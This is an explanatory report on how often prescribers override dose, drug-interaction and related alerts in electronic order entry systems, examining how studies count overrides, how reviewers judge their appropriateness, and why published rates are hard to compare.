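# Override Rates of Dose and Interaction Alerts in Electronic Prescribing

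## How do ordering systems warn prescribers, and what counts as an override?

Doctors and other clinicians enter prescriptions and other orders in software called an order entry system, known in the research literature as computerized provider order entry (CPOE). Most of these systems check each prescription against a list of drug rules and show the prescriber a warning, or alert, when the dose looks too high, when two of the patient's medicines may be harmful together, or when the order conflicts with an allergy, an existing prescription, or the patient's kidney function or age. A prescriber overrides an alert by dismissing it and continuing with the order. Across the 23 studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. How to interpret these rates depends a good deal on what the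 software checks and what researchers count.

Hospitals adopted these checks because so many medication errors begin with the order. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, cites a classic study of hospital inpatients in which about 90% of errors arose at ordering or transcribing, the step where someone else reads a handwritten order. In 1998 an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* linked computerized order entry to a 55% fall in serious medication errors. Payne and Weir (2015), in *What to Do About CPOE Alarm Fatigue*, describe how that article contributed to the influential report *To Err Is Human* and led purchasers of health care to press for the technology. However, they give the 55% as a fall in adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine), which overstates the study's finding.

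Fewer than one in ten US hospitals had order entry in 2005, when *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* was published. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the HITECH Act of 2009 put more than $30 billion into incentives for electronic records, with decision support among the conditions, and that over 95% of US hospitals now have such records. The Dutch healthcare inspectorate requires doctors to prescribe in systems with built-in safety alerts, according to *The support of medication reviews in hospitalised patients*.

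### One order, from the screen to the patient

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to give Bactrim, an antibiotic, to a patient who already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. The doctor picks the drug from a list and enters the dose, route, frequency and duration. The software checks the entry against the patient's chart and the knowledge base, a list of drug rules that most hospitals buy from a specialist company. Bactrim can increase the patient's exposure to warfarin, so a rule matches and an alert appears. The doctor then cancels the order, changes it or continues. If the order goes ahead, a pharmacist checks again for interactions and allergies before releasing the drug, and a nurse then has to bring the right dose to the right patient at the right time.

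Pharmacists and nurses may also see their own alerts. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), ONC, the US government's health-technology office, recommends that warnings reach the prescriber when selecting the drug, the pharmacist when filling the order and the nurse when giving the drug, and that dose checks run before the order goes to dispensing. At the Dutch university hospital described in *Physicians’ acceptance of pharmacists’ interventions in daily hospital practice*, prescribers get pop-up alerts, and pharmacists also phone them to propose changes.

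A dose-range alert is mostly arithmetic. Calvo-Cidoncha, Camacho-Hernando and colleagues (2022), in *OntoPharma*, set out the rules of a system that they built at Hospital Clínic in Barcelona and introduced on one internal medicine ward in July 2020. For each order the system computes

daily dose = single dose × number of doses in 24 hours

and, where the maximum is the same for every route, it adds up all the orders for one ingredient. A patient with orders for 1,000 mg of paracetamol into a vein every eight hours and 500 mg by mouth every eight hours therefore stands at 3,000 + 1,500 = 4,500 mg a day. (The paper prints 3,500, a slip in addition. Against the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg, that slip would decide whether the alert appears.) The system looks up the stored maximum for the drug, route and age group, and it shows an alert if the total is higher.

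A system may allow a margin above the maximum dose before it alerts. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied alerts in the intensive care units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016–17 that fired at 5% or more above the maximum daily dose. For paracetamol, that would mean 4,200 mg or more. The calculation also accounted for kidney function and weight, which matters because prescribers order many drugs in milligrams per kilogram. Of 1,418 overridden alerts, 15 followed apparent entry errors, such as an extra zero or a dose entered by weight when the prescriber meant a fixed dose.

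To check doses against kidney function, the Barcelona system takes the patient's latest filtration rate, an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear the blood, and compares the daily dose with the limits for the band that rate falls into. The daily limits leave out the size and timing of individual doses. Where the dosing guide allows 500 to 2,000 mg every 8 to 12 hours, the system stores 1,000 to 6,000 mg a day, so a single dose of 6,000 mg fits that range as well as three doses of 2,000 mg.

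Interaction alerts come from a table of drug pairs in the knowledge base, each with a severity grade and some advice. The software searches the table for every pair that a new order creates. For a patient with nine medicines, the median over a stay on the Barcelona ward, a tenth adds nine pairs, for a total of 45. The Barcelona system counts a pair only if the two prescriptions overlap in time, and all its dose and interaction checks exclude medicines ordered "as needed".

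The advice to prescribers depends on the interaction's grade. The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals on safety, runs a test in which hospitals enter dangerous orders for imaginary patients. Its *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) divides interactions into two levels. At level 1, the risk outweighs the benefit. For example, a patient should not take the antifungal itraconazole with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, because itraconazole increases exposure to simvastatin and so raises the risk of muscle breakdown. Bactrim with warfarin is a level 2 interaction. The doctor may prescribe both but should check the patient's clotting early and closely, and might lower the warfarin dose or choose another antibiotic. Commercial tables often have more grades. *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* describes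 one that runs from contraindicated through major and moderate to minor.

### Pop-ups, quiet messages and blocks

An interruptive alert stops the prescriber from continuing until they respond, usually by clicking a button or choosing a reason, while a passive alert needs no response. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes a system in which a coloured message appears under the prescription line while the doctor is still entering the details and disappears once the doctor revises the order as advised. Passive alerts save time but are easy to miss. In the usability study *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, 7 of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice a passive alert, and the researchers had to point it out.

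A hard stop is an alert that the prescriber cannot dismiss, so the order cannot go ahead as written. Leapfrog Group recommends hard stops for very few orders, such as giving vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, into the spinal canal. ONC, however, also uses the term for alerts that let the order through once the prescriber gives a reason, which are interruptive alerts that a prescriber can override. The definition in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* also includes blocks that can be lifted after a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist. Co and colleagues report that some hospitals get the same protection without an alert by removing the spinal route for vincristine from the menu, so nobody can order it that way and no alert is counted.

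Alerts also differ in timing. They may appear while the prescriber selects the drug and enters its details, at signing, or after the order is complete. Patient Safety & Quality Healthcare's *Decision Support in CPOE* (2008) ranks as least desirable a message that appears when the physician tries to sign a finished series of orders, because the physician then has to reopen each one. An intensive care unit mentioned in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* had late, interruptive alerts for duplicate orders, and prescribers apparently dismissed some without reading them. Timing is still a problem; *Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) describes the redesign of three interruptive alerts that fitted badly into clinicians' work at a large health system.

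### Why purchased knowledge bases warn broadly

Companies that sell knowledge bases supply the same rules to many hospitals with different patients, so it is safer for them to include nearly every alert and let each hospital turn some off. Co and colleagues, two of whom work for the vendor, tested a widely used product called Medi-Span. By default, it displays every possible alert. Hospitals can reduce the number by raising the minimum severity for interaction alerts or the percentage by which a dose must exceed the maximum to trigger an alert. With every alert on, Medi-Span scored 94% on a 2018 version of the Leapfrog test, which gives credit for each unsafe order that draws a warning. Hospitals using Medi-Span with their own settings averaged 65.7% that year. Reducing alerts can therefore remove important warnings as well as unimportant ones.

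*Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* points out that no standard determines what belongs on the list of drug interactions. The makers of Sfinx, an interaction database used across Sweden and Finland, tried to be restrictive but still included more than 20,000 drug pairs, according to *Development and pilot testing of PHARAO*. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, researchers checked patients' medicines against three databases and found 1,684 interacting pairs, of which only 318 (18.9%) appeared in all three. One database rated 37.4% of its pairs as severe, while another rated only 0.9% as severe.

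The rules can also oversimplify the pharmacology. In the 2025 study *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all high-severity, and judged the content of 112 (17.3%) inappropriate. Twenty-eight of those warned of too much potassium because a patient on a drug that can raise it, such as ramipril, was also getting a product with very little potassium, such as the laxative Movicol.

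Which drugs trigger alerts can depend heavily on the knowledge base a hospital buys. Samsung Medical Center in Seoul replaced one purchased knowledge base with another in May 2019 and kept the same passive display. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared emergency department orders from the 16 months before the change with those from August 2019 to December 2020. Alerts on the painkiller ketorolac fell from 62.2 to 8.3 per 100 orders, and alerts on a sodium bicarbonate injection rose from 0.1 to 57.5. The rate across all drugs rose only slightly, from 12.6 to 14.1.

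### Counting overrides

A prescriber who cancels the order or changes it as recommended has accepted the alert rather than overridden it. Studies repeatedly use three measures.

override rate (%) = overridden alerts ÷ alerts shown × 100

acceptance rate (%) = 100 − override rate

alert burden = alerts shown ÷ orders × 100

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* provides a worked example with its counts from two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017.

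| | Medication orders | Alerts shown | Alerts overridden | Alert burden (per 100 orders) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 4,251,481 | 1,652,434 | 1,616,437 | 38.9 | 97.8% |
| Inpatients | 862,829 | 2,794,296 | 2,615,306 | 323.9 | 93.6% |
| All | 5,114,310 | 4,446,730 | 4,231,743 | 86.9 | 95.2% |

Inpatient prescribers saw more than three alerts per drug ordered, eight times the outpatient rate, but override rates in the two settings differed by only four percentage points. Almost 80% of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs, so the overall override rate of 95.2% is a poor estimate of the rate for dose or interaction alerts.

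Researchers also have to decide what counts as one alert or one override. Jung and colleagues merged repeated alerts to the same doctor about the same drug for the same patient, though another team might have counted each one. They recorded a dose alert as accepted if the doctor lowered the dose as advised, but an interaction alert only if the doctor withdrew the drug. Hard stops also complicate comparisons. Nobody can override them, so a hospital that includes them in its alert total gets a lower override rate.

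Computer logs can record an alert as accepted when the doctor only delayed the order. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed the charts for 382 alerts from the same Seoul emergency department, 200 that the log recorded as overridden and 182 that it did not. They counted an override whenever the doctor had placed the identical order for the same patient again within 48 hours. By that definition, doctors overrode 355 of the alerts (92.9%), including at least 155 of the 182 that they had apparently accepted. An earlier study at the hospital, based on logs alone, had put the override rate at 61.9%. The reclassified alerts are better evidence of the definition's effect than the gap between the two rates. That gap exaggerates the effect, because Park and colleagues drew their sample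 from 20 alerts that doctors overrode especially often and the knowledge base had changed in the meantime.

Even a careful count of overrides records only what happened on a screen, not whether the prescriber read the warning or what the prescriber did next. With a passive alert, the prescriber may have continued without noticing it. A doctor who orders Bactrim for a patient on warfarin, reads the alert, books an early clotting test and continues has done what Leapfrog Group advises, but the log records an override. This may be common. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that prescribers at a Saudi hospital in 2020 gave monitoring as recommended as their reason for 33% of interaction overrides, and adjusting the dose as recommended for another 27.1%. A reason picked from a menu shows only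 what the prescriber intended to do, and many overrides have no recorded reason. In the Boston intensive care units, only 22.9% of overrides had one.

Patients do not always receive the drug after an override. Nurses gave it after 811 of the 1,418 Boston overrides. The drug reached the patient after 62.9% of the overrides that reviewers judged clinically justified and 12.6% of those they judged mistaken. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers may have caught the wrong doses later, but they do not report who stopped which order.

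## How often are dose and interaction alerts overridden?

Prescribers override about 80% to 90% of drug interaction alerts, according to two recent reviews that pooled the evidence. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the average at 79.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.0% to 86.7%. Of the 44 studies in their review, 25 report how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. A Brazilian review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90% (85% to 95%). Dose alerts have been studied much less. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives only a range for them, 82% to 96.8%, and three of the studies behind that range come from intensive care in Massachusetts.

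A hospital cannot use either confidence interval to predict the override rate on its own wards, because the interval describes only the uncertainty of the average. Rates in the individual studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues pooled ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the Brazilian review, I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 100%. When results vary this much, the usual pooling methods give a study of 100 alerts almost as much weight as a study of three million, so the average depends heavily on which studies the reviewers included.

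*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) lists 34 studies of interaction alerts, the smallest with 85 alerts and the largest with 3,096,348 from ten US sites. Prescribers overrode 91% of the alerts in the largest study, which supplies about three-quarters of all the alerts in the list. Across the 29 studies that report both the number of alerts and the number overridden, the combined override rate is about 90%. That is a fair estimate for the average alert but not for the average hospital, because larger studies contribute more alerts to the total.

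Fifteen of the 34 studies took place wholly or partly in Massachusetts, and at least two of them appear to describe the same alerts. Both cover 24,849 alerts over 36 months at two outpatient sites, but one lists 14,966 overrides (60.2%) and the other 13,766 (55.4%). The lower percentage is also the bottom of O'Sullivan and colleagues' range. The counts differ by exactly 1,200, which could be due to a typing error or a different counting rule.

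The older review's range of 46.2% to 96.2% also needs correcting. The review gives the 46.2% for a study of inpatients at a Massachusetts teaching hospital in 2009–11, which is also the subject of AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). The study's abstract gives 73.3% for allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts together. The review lists six alert types beside its 46.2%, so the two percentages evidently have different denominators. For interaction alerts alone, the rate was 68.2%. Villa Zapata and colleagues' table has a similar problem. It lists 89% as the interaction rate at a British children's hospital, but the 2020 review gives 73.0% for interactions and 89.0% for all alerts.

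### The early figures

The range of override rates still cited in newer papers, 49% to 96%, comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. By then, several American groups had reported very high rates. Payne and colleagues (2002) counted 95 overrides among 108 interaction alerts (88%) at two sites in Washington State. Weingart and colleagues (2003) found that primary care doctors in Massachusetts overrode 2,959 of 3,129 interaction alerts (95%) from October to December 2000.

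Larger samples had similar override rates. HospiMedica's *Doctors issuing electronic prescriptions override most safety alerts* describes a study of 3.5 million electronic prescriptions from January to September 2006. About one in 15 triggered an interaction or allergy alert, and clinicians overrode more than 90% of the interaction alerts and 77% of the allergy alerts. In a paper subtitled "no evidence of progress", researchers who returned to Washington State for four days in June 2013 reported that prescribers at two sites overrode 1,097 of 1,157 interaction alerts (95%).

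Some early rates were lower. A study at 31 Massachusetts outpatient sites in 2004–05 found that doctors overrode 58% of 1,078 interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) reported that doctors in primary care practices overrode 60% of the 24,849 alerts shown in 2009–11. Those practices' interaction rules had been screened to minimize clinically unimportant warnings, unlike most purchased knowledge bases.

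In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) examined 342,338 alerts at two Boston hospitals from 2004 to 2013. Each alert warned that a patient had a recorded allergy to an opioid painkiller. The override rate rose over the decade to 89.7% in 2013.

### Newer figures, and figures from outside the United States

Override rates are also high outside the United States, where Villa Zapata and colleagues found a range of 57% to 95%, compared with 55% to 98% inside it. Alanazi and colleagues studied a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors entered 92,272 drug orders for inpatients in 2020 and saw 7,098 interaction alerts, or 7.7 per 100 orders. The doctors overrode 6,551 of these alerts (92.3%).

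University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium shows far fewer interruptive alerts of the most serious kind, but its doctors override most of those too. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts for more than 4.2 million prescriptions between January 2019 and January 2021, or less than one per 100 prescriptions. Doctors overrode 88.2% of the alerts, which required them to type a reason and confirm it with a password.

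Papers published in 2025 and 2026 mostly analyse orders from 2023 and 2024, and their results are more mixed. The highest rate was at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). For opioids, the drugs studied in the Boston series, the rate was 99.1%.

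Results were quite different at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai in 2024, where the software flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions and doctors still issued 67.0% of them (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*). Doctors issued 98.3% of the prescriptions flagged because the drug did not fit the diagnosis, 72.3% of those flagged as duplicates, and only 32.2% of those flagged for dose or frequency.

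Two other recent studies describe alerts that use more information about the patient. A hospital in Taiwan tested software that flags a prescription when no recorded diagnosis explains the drug. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that doctors accepted 56.6% of the software's 10,006 alerts in 2023. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37.4%) between 2020 and 2024, with no clear trend. Neither system checks ordinary drug interactions, so these rates don't show that prescribers have become more willing to accept interaction alerts.

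Results for kidney-function alerts vary widely between studies. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports a 100% override rate in a recently installed Boston system, which in 2017–18 showed 37,100 alerts advising a different dose and 5,095 advising against the drug. The 2025 review *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* describes an older hospital system in which 15% of 97,151 kidney alerts led to a changed dose or interval. It also describes an emergency department where 31 of 73 alerts (42%) did not lead to a suitable dose reduction.

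### Rates by type of alert

Alert types are most usefully compared within a single system, where the prescribers and the counting method are the same. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* covers 157,483 alerts from one such system, on about two million outpatient orders. The alerts date from 2009–11 and include the primary care interaction alerts above. Doctors most often overrode suggestions to substitute a drug on the hospital's preferred list (85.0%), followed by advice about age (79.0%) and kidney function (78.0%). The remaining rates, from the 2020 review, are 77.4% for allergies, 60.2% for interactions and 28.6% for duplicates.

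The table below compares these with other studies that give a usable count. The Shanghai rate is the share of flagged prescriptions that doctors issued.

| Alert type | Setting and years | Alerts | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Intensive care, Boston, 2016–17 | about 1,500 | 93.0% | Wong and colleagues |
| Dose or frequency | Eye, ear, nose and throat hospital, Shanghai, 2024 | 30,734 | 32.2% | Tang and colleagues |
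| Interaction | Primary care, Massachusetts, 2009–11 | 24,849 | 60% | *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* |
| Interaction, "very severe" only | Hospital, Leuven, 2019–21 | 38,409 | 88.2% | Van De Sijpe and colleagues |
| Interaction | Inpatients, Medina, 2020 | 7,098 | 92.3% | Alanazi and colleagues |
| Kidney function | Hospital, Boston, 2017–18 | 42,195 | 100% | EHRIntelligence |
| Allergy | Hospital, Birmingham, Alabama, 2023 | 101,492 | 98.9% | Masud and colleagues |
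| Duplicate | Outpatients, Massachusetts, 2009–11 | about 52,100 | 28.6% | HealthExec |
| Duplicate | Eye, ear, nose and throat hospital, Shanghai, 2024 | 9,816 | 72.3% | Tang and colleagues |

The override rate for each type of alert varies from one hospital to another. Doctors in the Massachusetts outpatient study overrode fewer than a third of duplicate alerts. At a hospital in Tel Aviv, according to the 2020 review, prescribers overrode 96.0% of duplicate alerts, a higher rate than for dose (92.1%), kidney function (92.3%) or interaction alerts (95.6%).

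### Why the rates are hard to compare

Much of the variation in override rates comes from differences in the mix of alerts counted. Duplicates made up a third of the Massachusetts outpatient alerts, and doctors accepted most of them. The overall override rate was 52.6%, but it would have been about 65% without the duplicates. At the two Saudi hospitals, where most alerts were for duplicates, doctors must have overridden a far larger share of them than in Massachusetts. The overall override rate for "medication alerts" can therefore rise or fall substantially without any change in how doctors respond to dose or interaction alerts.

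A single rule can change the override rate. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital revised the dose limits of mometasone, a steroid nasal spray, for children aged 3 to 11. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year they came to 17,729, and doctors withheld 85% of them. Doctors issued 32% of all prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency. If the spray prescriptions all fall in that category, as seems likely, the share without them is 56%.

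Studies also differ in what they count as accepting an alert. In Shanghai, doctors revised 15,410 of the flagged prescriptions that they went on to issue. Counting these revisions as acceptance would lower the overall override rate from 67.0% to 54.6%. In the Taiwanese study, a doctor accepted an alert by adding a suggested diagnosis to the record, and could do so without changing the drug. Its acceptance rate of 56.6% is therefore closer to a measure of more complete records than of safer prescribing, although a missing diagnosis may well matter to the next doctor.

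Repeated alerts can also distort override rates. The allergy alerts in Alabama concerned 9,111 patients, who averaged 11.1 alerts each. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, often after someone had recorded the allergy. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take morphine may have to override the warning at every new order, and each override counts again. Tang and colleagues removed 18,198 duplicate records, about 13% of all flagged records, before calculating their rates, but other teams may leave duplicates in.

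In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already taken a drug of this kind. Its counts imply that they overrode only 37 of the 949 alerts (4%) for everyone else. Earlier treatment may also help to explain the large differences between specialties, from 4% in emergency care to 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology, where doctors are more likely to be renewing a prescription. But emergency doctors at a Korean hospital overrode 94% of interaction alerts in 2009–13, according to the 2020 review, while doctors on its general wards overrode 57%.

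The knowledge base and its settings determine which situations produce an alert. Leuven's software checks for interacting drugs within seven days before and after each new prescription, even if the patient never takes the two together. Half of the "very severe" alerts involved one of the newer anticoagulants and another anticoagulant, usually because a doctor was replacing one with the other. Doctors overrode 92.2% of these alerts, most often because the treatments did not overlap, according to the reasons they gave. Without the anticoagulant alerts, the override rate would still be about 84%, so the wide search window explains only a small part of the total. Villa Zapata and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed did not report which knowledge base produced the alerts, so this kind of check is impossible for most of the literature.

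Allergy rules can be just as broad. Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest involved a drug from the same class or a related group, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. Prescribers overrode 98.7% of the exact-match alerts, almost the same rate as for the others. Masud and colleagues suggest that the rates are so high because many patients had evidently tolerated the drug, or because prescribers may dismiss most interruptive alerts out of habit. However, the hospital's clinicians overrode 81.3% of all interruptive alerts, so they do not respond to every kind in the same way.

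Hard stops lower a hospital's override rate more when they make up a larger share of its alerts. The Shanghai hospital had 3,427 alerts at its mandatory level, which required the doctor to revise the prescription before issuing it. Excluding them would raise the overall rate only from 67.0% to 68.8%. The difference would be much larger at a hospital that blocked a tenth of its flagged orders.

The length and timing of a study can also affect the override rate it finds. Half of the studies in Villa Zapata and colleagues' review collected data for less than a year, and one lasted four days. In Taiwan, acceptance of alerts fell from 72% to 51% during 2023 and then levelled off, so a study of the early period alone would have found an override rate of about 28%, and one of the later period about 49%.

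### Are severe alerts overridden less often?

Prescribers seem to take more notice of some severe alerts, but the difference is usually small. In a Massachusetts study of over 16,000 interaction alerts from a newly installed commercial system, prescribers overrode nearly 96% of all alerts and 87% of the high-priority ones, according to AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*.

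The difference was even smaller at other hospitals. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about allergies with potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The gap is statistically significant because there were so many alerts, but it amounts to four more acceptances per 1,000 alerts. In Tel Aviv, the override rate was 96.0% for major interactions and 95.6% for interactions in general. In the 2006 study of 3.5 million prescriptions, clinicians typically dismissed even high-severity alerts when the two drugs were commonly combined to treat a particular disease.

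The lower rates for severe warnings come from systems that differ in other ways. At a Japanese hospital that showed alerts only for combinations that the package inserts advise against, doctors overrode 111 of 170 alerts, or 65.3%. To override one, they first had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily (*Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, 2015). Some doctors may have heeded the alert because the pharmacist persuaded them or because getting the password was inconvenient. In the painkiller study, the alert looked the same whatever the clinician's specialty but was based on the patient's own test result. The override rate was 30% for patients who break the drugs down most slowly and 39% for those with a milder impairment.

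Doctors can also treat alerts of the same severity grade very differently. Among the "very severe" interactions that came up more than 100 times in Leuven, override rates ranged from 43.4%, for droperidol or pimozide with certain antibiotics, to 94.5%, for simvastatin or atorvastatin with an azole antifungal. The second group includes simvastatin with itraconazole, which Leapfrog Group gives as an example of a combination whose risk outweighs its benefit. Some of the doctors who overrode these statin alerts had probably stopped the statin before starting the antifungal, but the seven-day window would still have produced an alert and the log would have recorded an override.

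## How many overrides are mistakes?

A log records that a doctor overrode an alert, but not whether the doctor was right to. To find out, researchers read the patients' charts for a sample of overrides and judge each decision. The share they call mistakes has ranged from 0% to 100%, mainly because the alerts differ so much. Reviewers find nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug alerts justified, but almost no overrides of alerts for the few drug combinations that a hospital once blocked outright. The share also depends on the reviewers' criteria, sometimes heavily.

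### How reviewers judge an override

A team of doctors and pharmacists, sometimes with nurses, first writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier studies and its own experience. Two reviewers then apply the criteria to each override, and a third settles disagreements. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) describes its criteria in unusual detail. The researchers examined 93 overrides from the Boston intensive care units between June and November 2016. For each one, the prescriber had chosen "Inaccurate warning" from a menu of reasons.

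| Type of alert | The override is a mistake if |
|---|---|
| Allergy | the chart records an immune reaction to the drug, the patient has not tolerated the drug since, and nobody is desensitizing the patient to it |
| Interaction | the combination puts the patient at risk of the harm in question, however rare |
| Kidney function | the patient's kidneys work poorly and the dose makes no allowance for it |
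| Overdose | published literature does not support the dose, even given the patient's condition |
| Weight | the drug needs a weight-based dose and the prescriber did not use one or used it wrongly |

Researchers usually report how well the reviewers agreed as kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

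A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers of the "Inaccurate warning" overrides agreed on 94% of cases and found 66% of the overrides appropriate. Two people who each called 66% of cases appropriate at random would agree 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), so κ is (0.94 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.87.

Values this high are normal. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found a range of 0.79 to 0.97. Part of the agreement comes from how teams develop their criteria. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, revised theirs until they agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial cases, then reported a κ of 0.93 for the study itself.

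Wong and colleagues report a κ of 0.87 for high-dose alerts, which is hard to reconcile with their report that the two reviewers, a pharmacist and a research assistant, agreed on 88.0% of cases. If the reviewers were choosing only between appropriate and inappropriate, 88% agreement could not give a κ above about 0.76. With nearly nine in ten overrides judged appropriate, the κ would be about 0.4. Perhaps the reviewers were choosing among several criteria, or perhaps one of the numbers is wrong. If the 88% does refer to the verdicts, the reviewers at first disagreed about some 170 overrides, more than the 159 they eventually judged inappropriate.

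A high κ also can't show that the criteria are right, because two reviewers who apply the same bad rule will agree. The interaction rule in the table classes all 15 interaction overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" as mistakes. Most of these alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heart's electrical cycle, and so can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, such as ondansetron, for nausea, with the antidepressant citalopram. Another study in the same units, from July 2016 to April 2017, also dealt mostly with QT interactions. Its criteria included the patient's QT interval before treatment, sex and past use of the drugs. Its reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate, with an overall κ of 0.89.

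The 15 overrides were an unusual group, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. But almost every interaction alert warns of a real risk, even if a rare one, so a rule that ignores how rare the risk is will count nearly every override as a mistake. In the 2020 review, the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 95%, and the 0% comes from these 15 cases.

Dose alerts show a similar discrepancy. In the study with the QT criteria, reviewers judged 18 of 41 dose overrides appropriate (43.9%). Twenty-three of the 41 were for the sedative lorazepam, so at least five lorazepam overrides were judged inappropriate. Wong and colleagues, working in the same units over most of the same months, judged all 70 of their lorazepam overrides appropriate. The two studies selected their alerts differently, and the patients may have differed too, but a reader who saw only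 the κ values would expect much more consistent verdicts.

### Do prescribers do what they promise?

Many systems prompt the prescriber to choose a reason for an override, and reviewers may take that reason into account. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the reasons recorded for interaction alerts at ten US sites in 2016. The most common reason was that the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions, which accounted for about 796,000 of two million recorded reasons (40%), followed by "not clinically significant" (20%) and "benefit outweighs risk" (18%).

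Two-thirds of those two million reasons came from a single site that made them compulsory, so the ranking depends heavily on that site's prescribers and menu. Only five of the ten sites offered a reason such as "will monitor". The menus ranged from 3 to 100 choices, and many sites used the same list for every type of alert. Prescribers explained nearly 85,000 interaction overrides, 4% of the total, with reasons that had nothing to do with interactions, such as that the patient was not pregnant or did not have the stated allergy. Some prescribers must also have picked a plausible reason just to get past the screen, and nobody can identify those cases from the log.

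Even prescribers who sincerely promise to monitor a patient can easily forget. At nine of the ten sites, they had to leave the alert and order the blood test or heart tracing separately. The tenth site let them order it from the alert, but only for a few interactions.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* followed up on overrides in the Massachusetts primary care practices. The researchers selected the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 alerts, then randomly sampled eight overrides from each, 496 in all. They judged 338 of these (68.2%) appropriate.

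For 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor as recommended, and the charts showed monitoring in 43 of them (35.5%). Prescribers who promised to adjust the dose did somewhat better. In 21 of 35 cases, they adjusted it or did the necessary monitoring. When prescribers said the patient had already tolerated the combination, the records supported this in 63 of 78 cases.

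The time limits for monitoring were fairly generous. For a patient on warfarin, a clotting test ordered within three weeks counted as monitoring, though a patient given Bactrim might have finished the antibiotic by then. But some patients may have had tests at another clinic that did not appear in the record.

The researchers classed 338 overrides as appropriate, whether or not the prescriber took the promised precaution. Prescribers took it in 214 of those cases. If only those 214 count as appropriate, the share of overrides that were appropriate falls from 68.2% to 43.1%.

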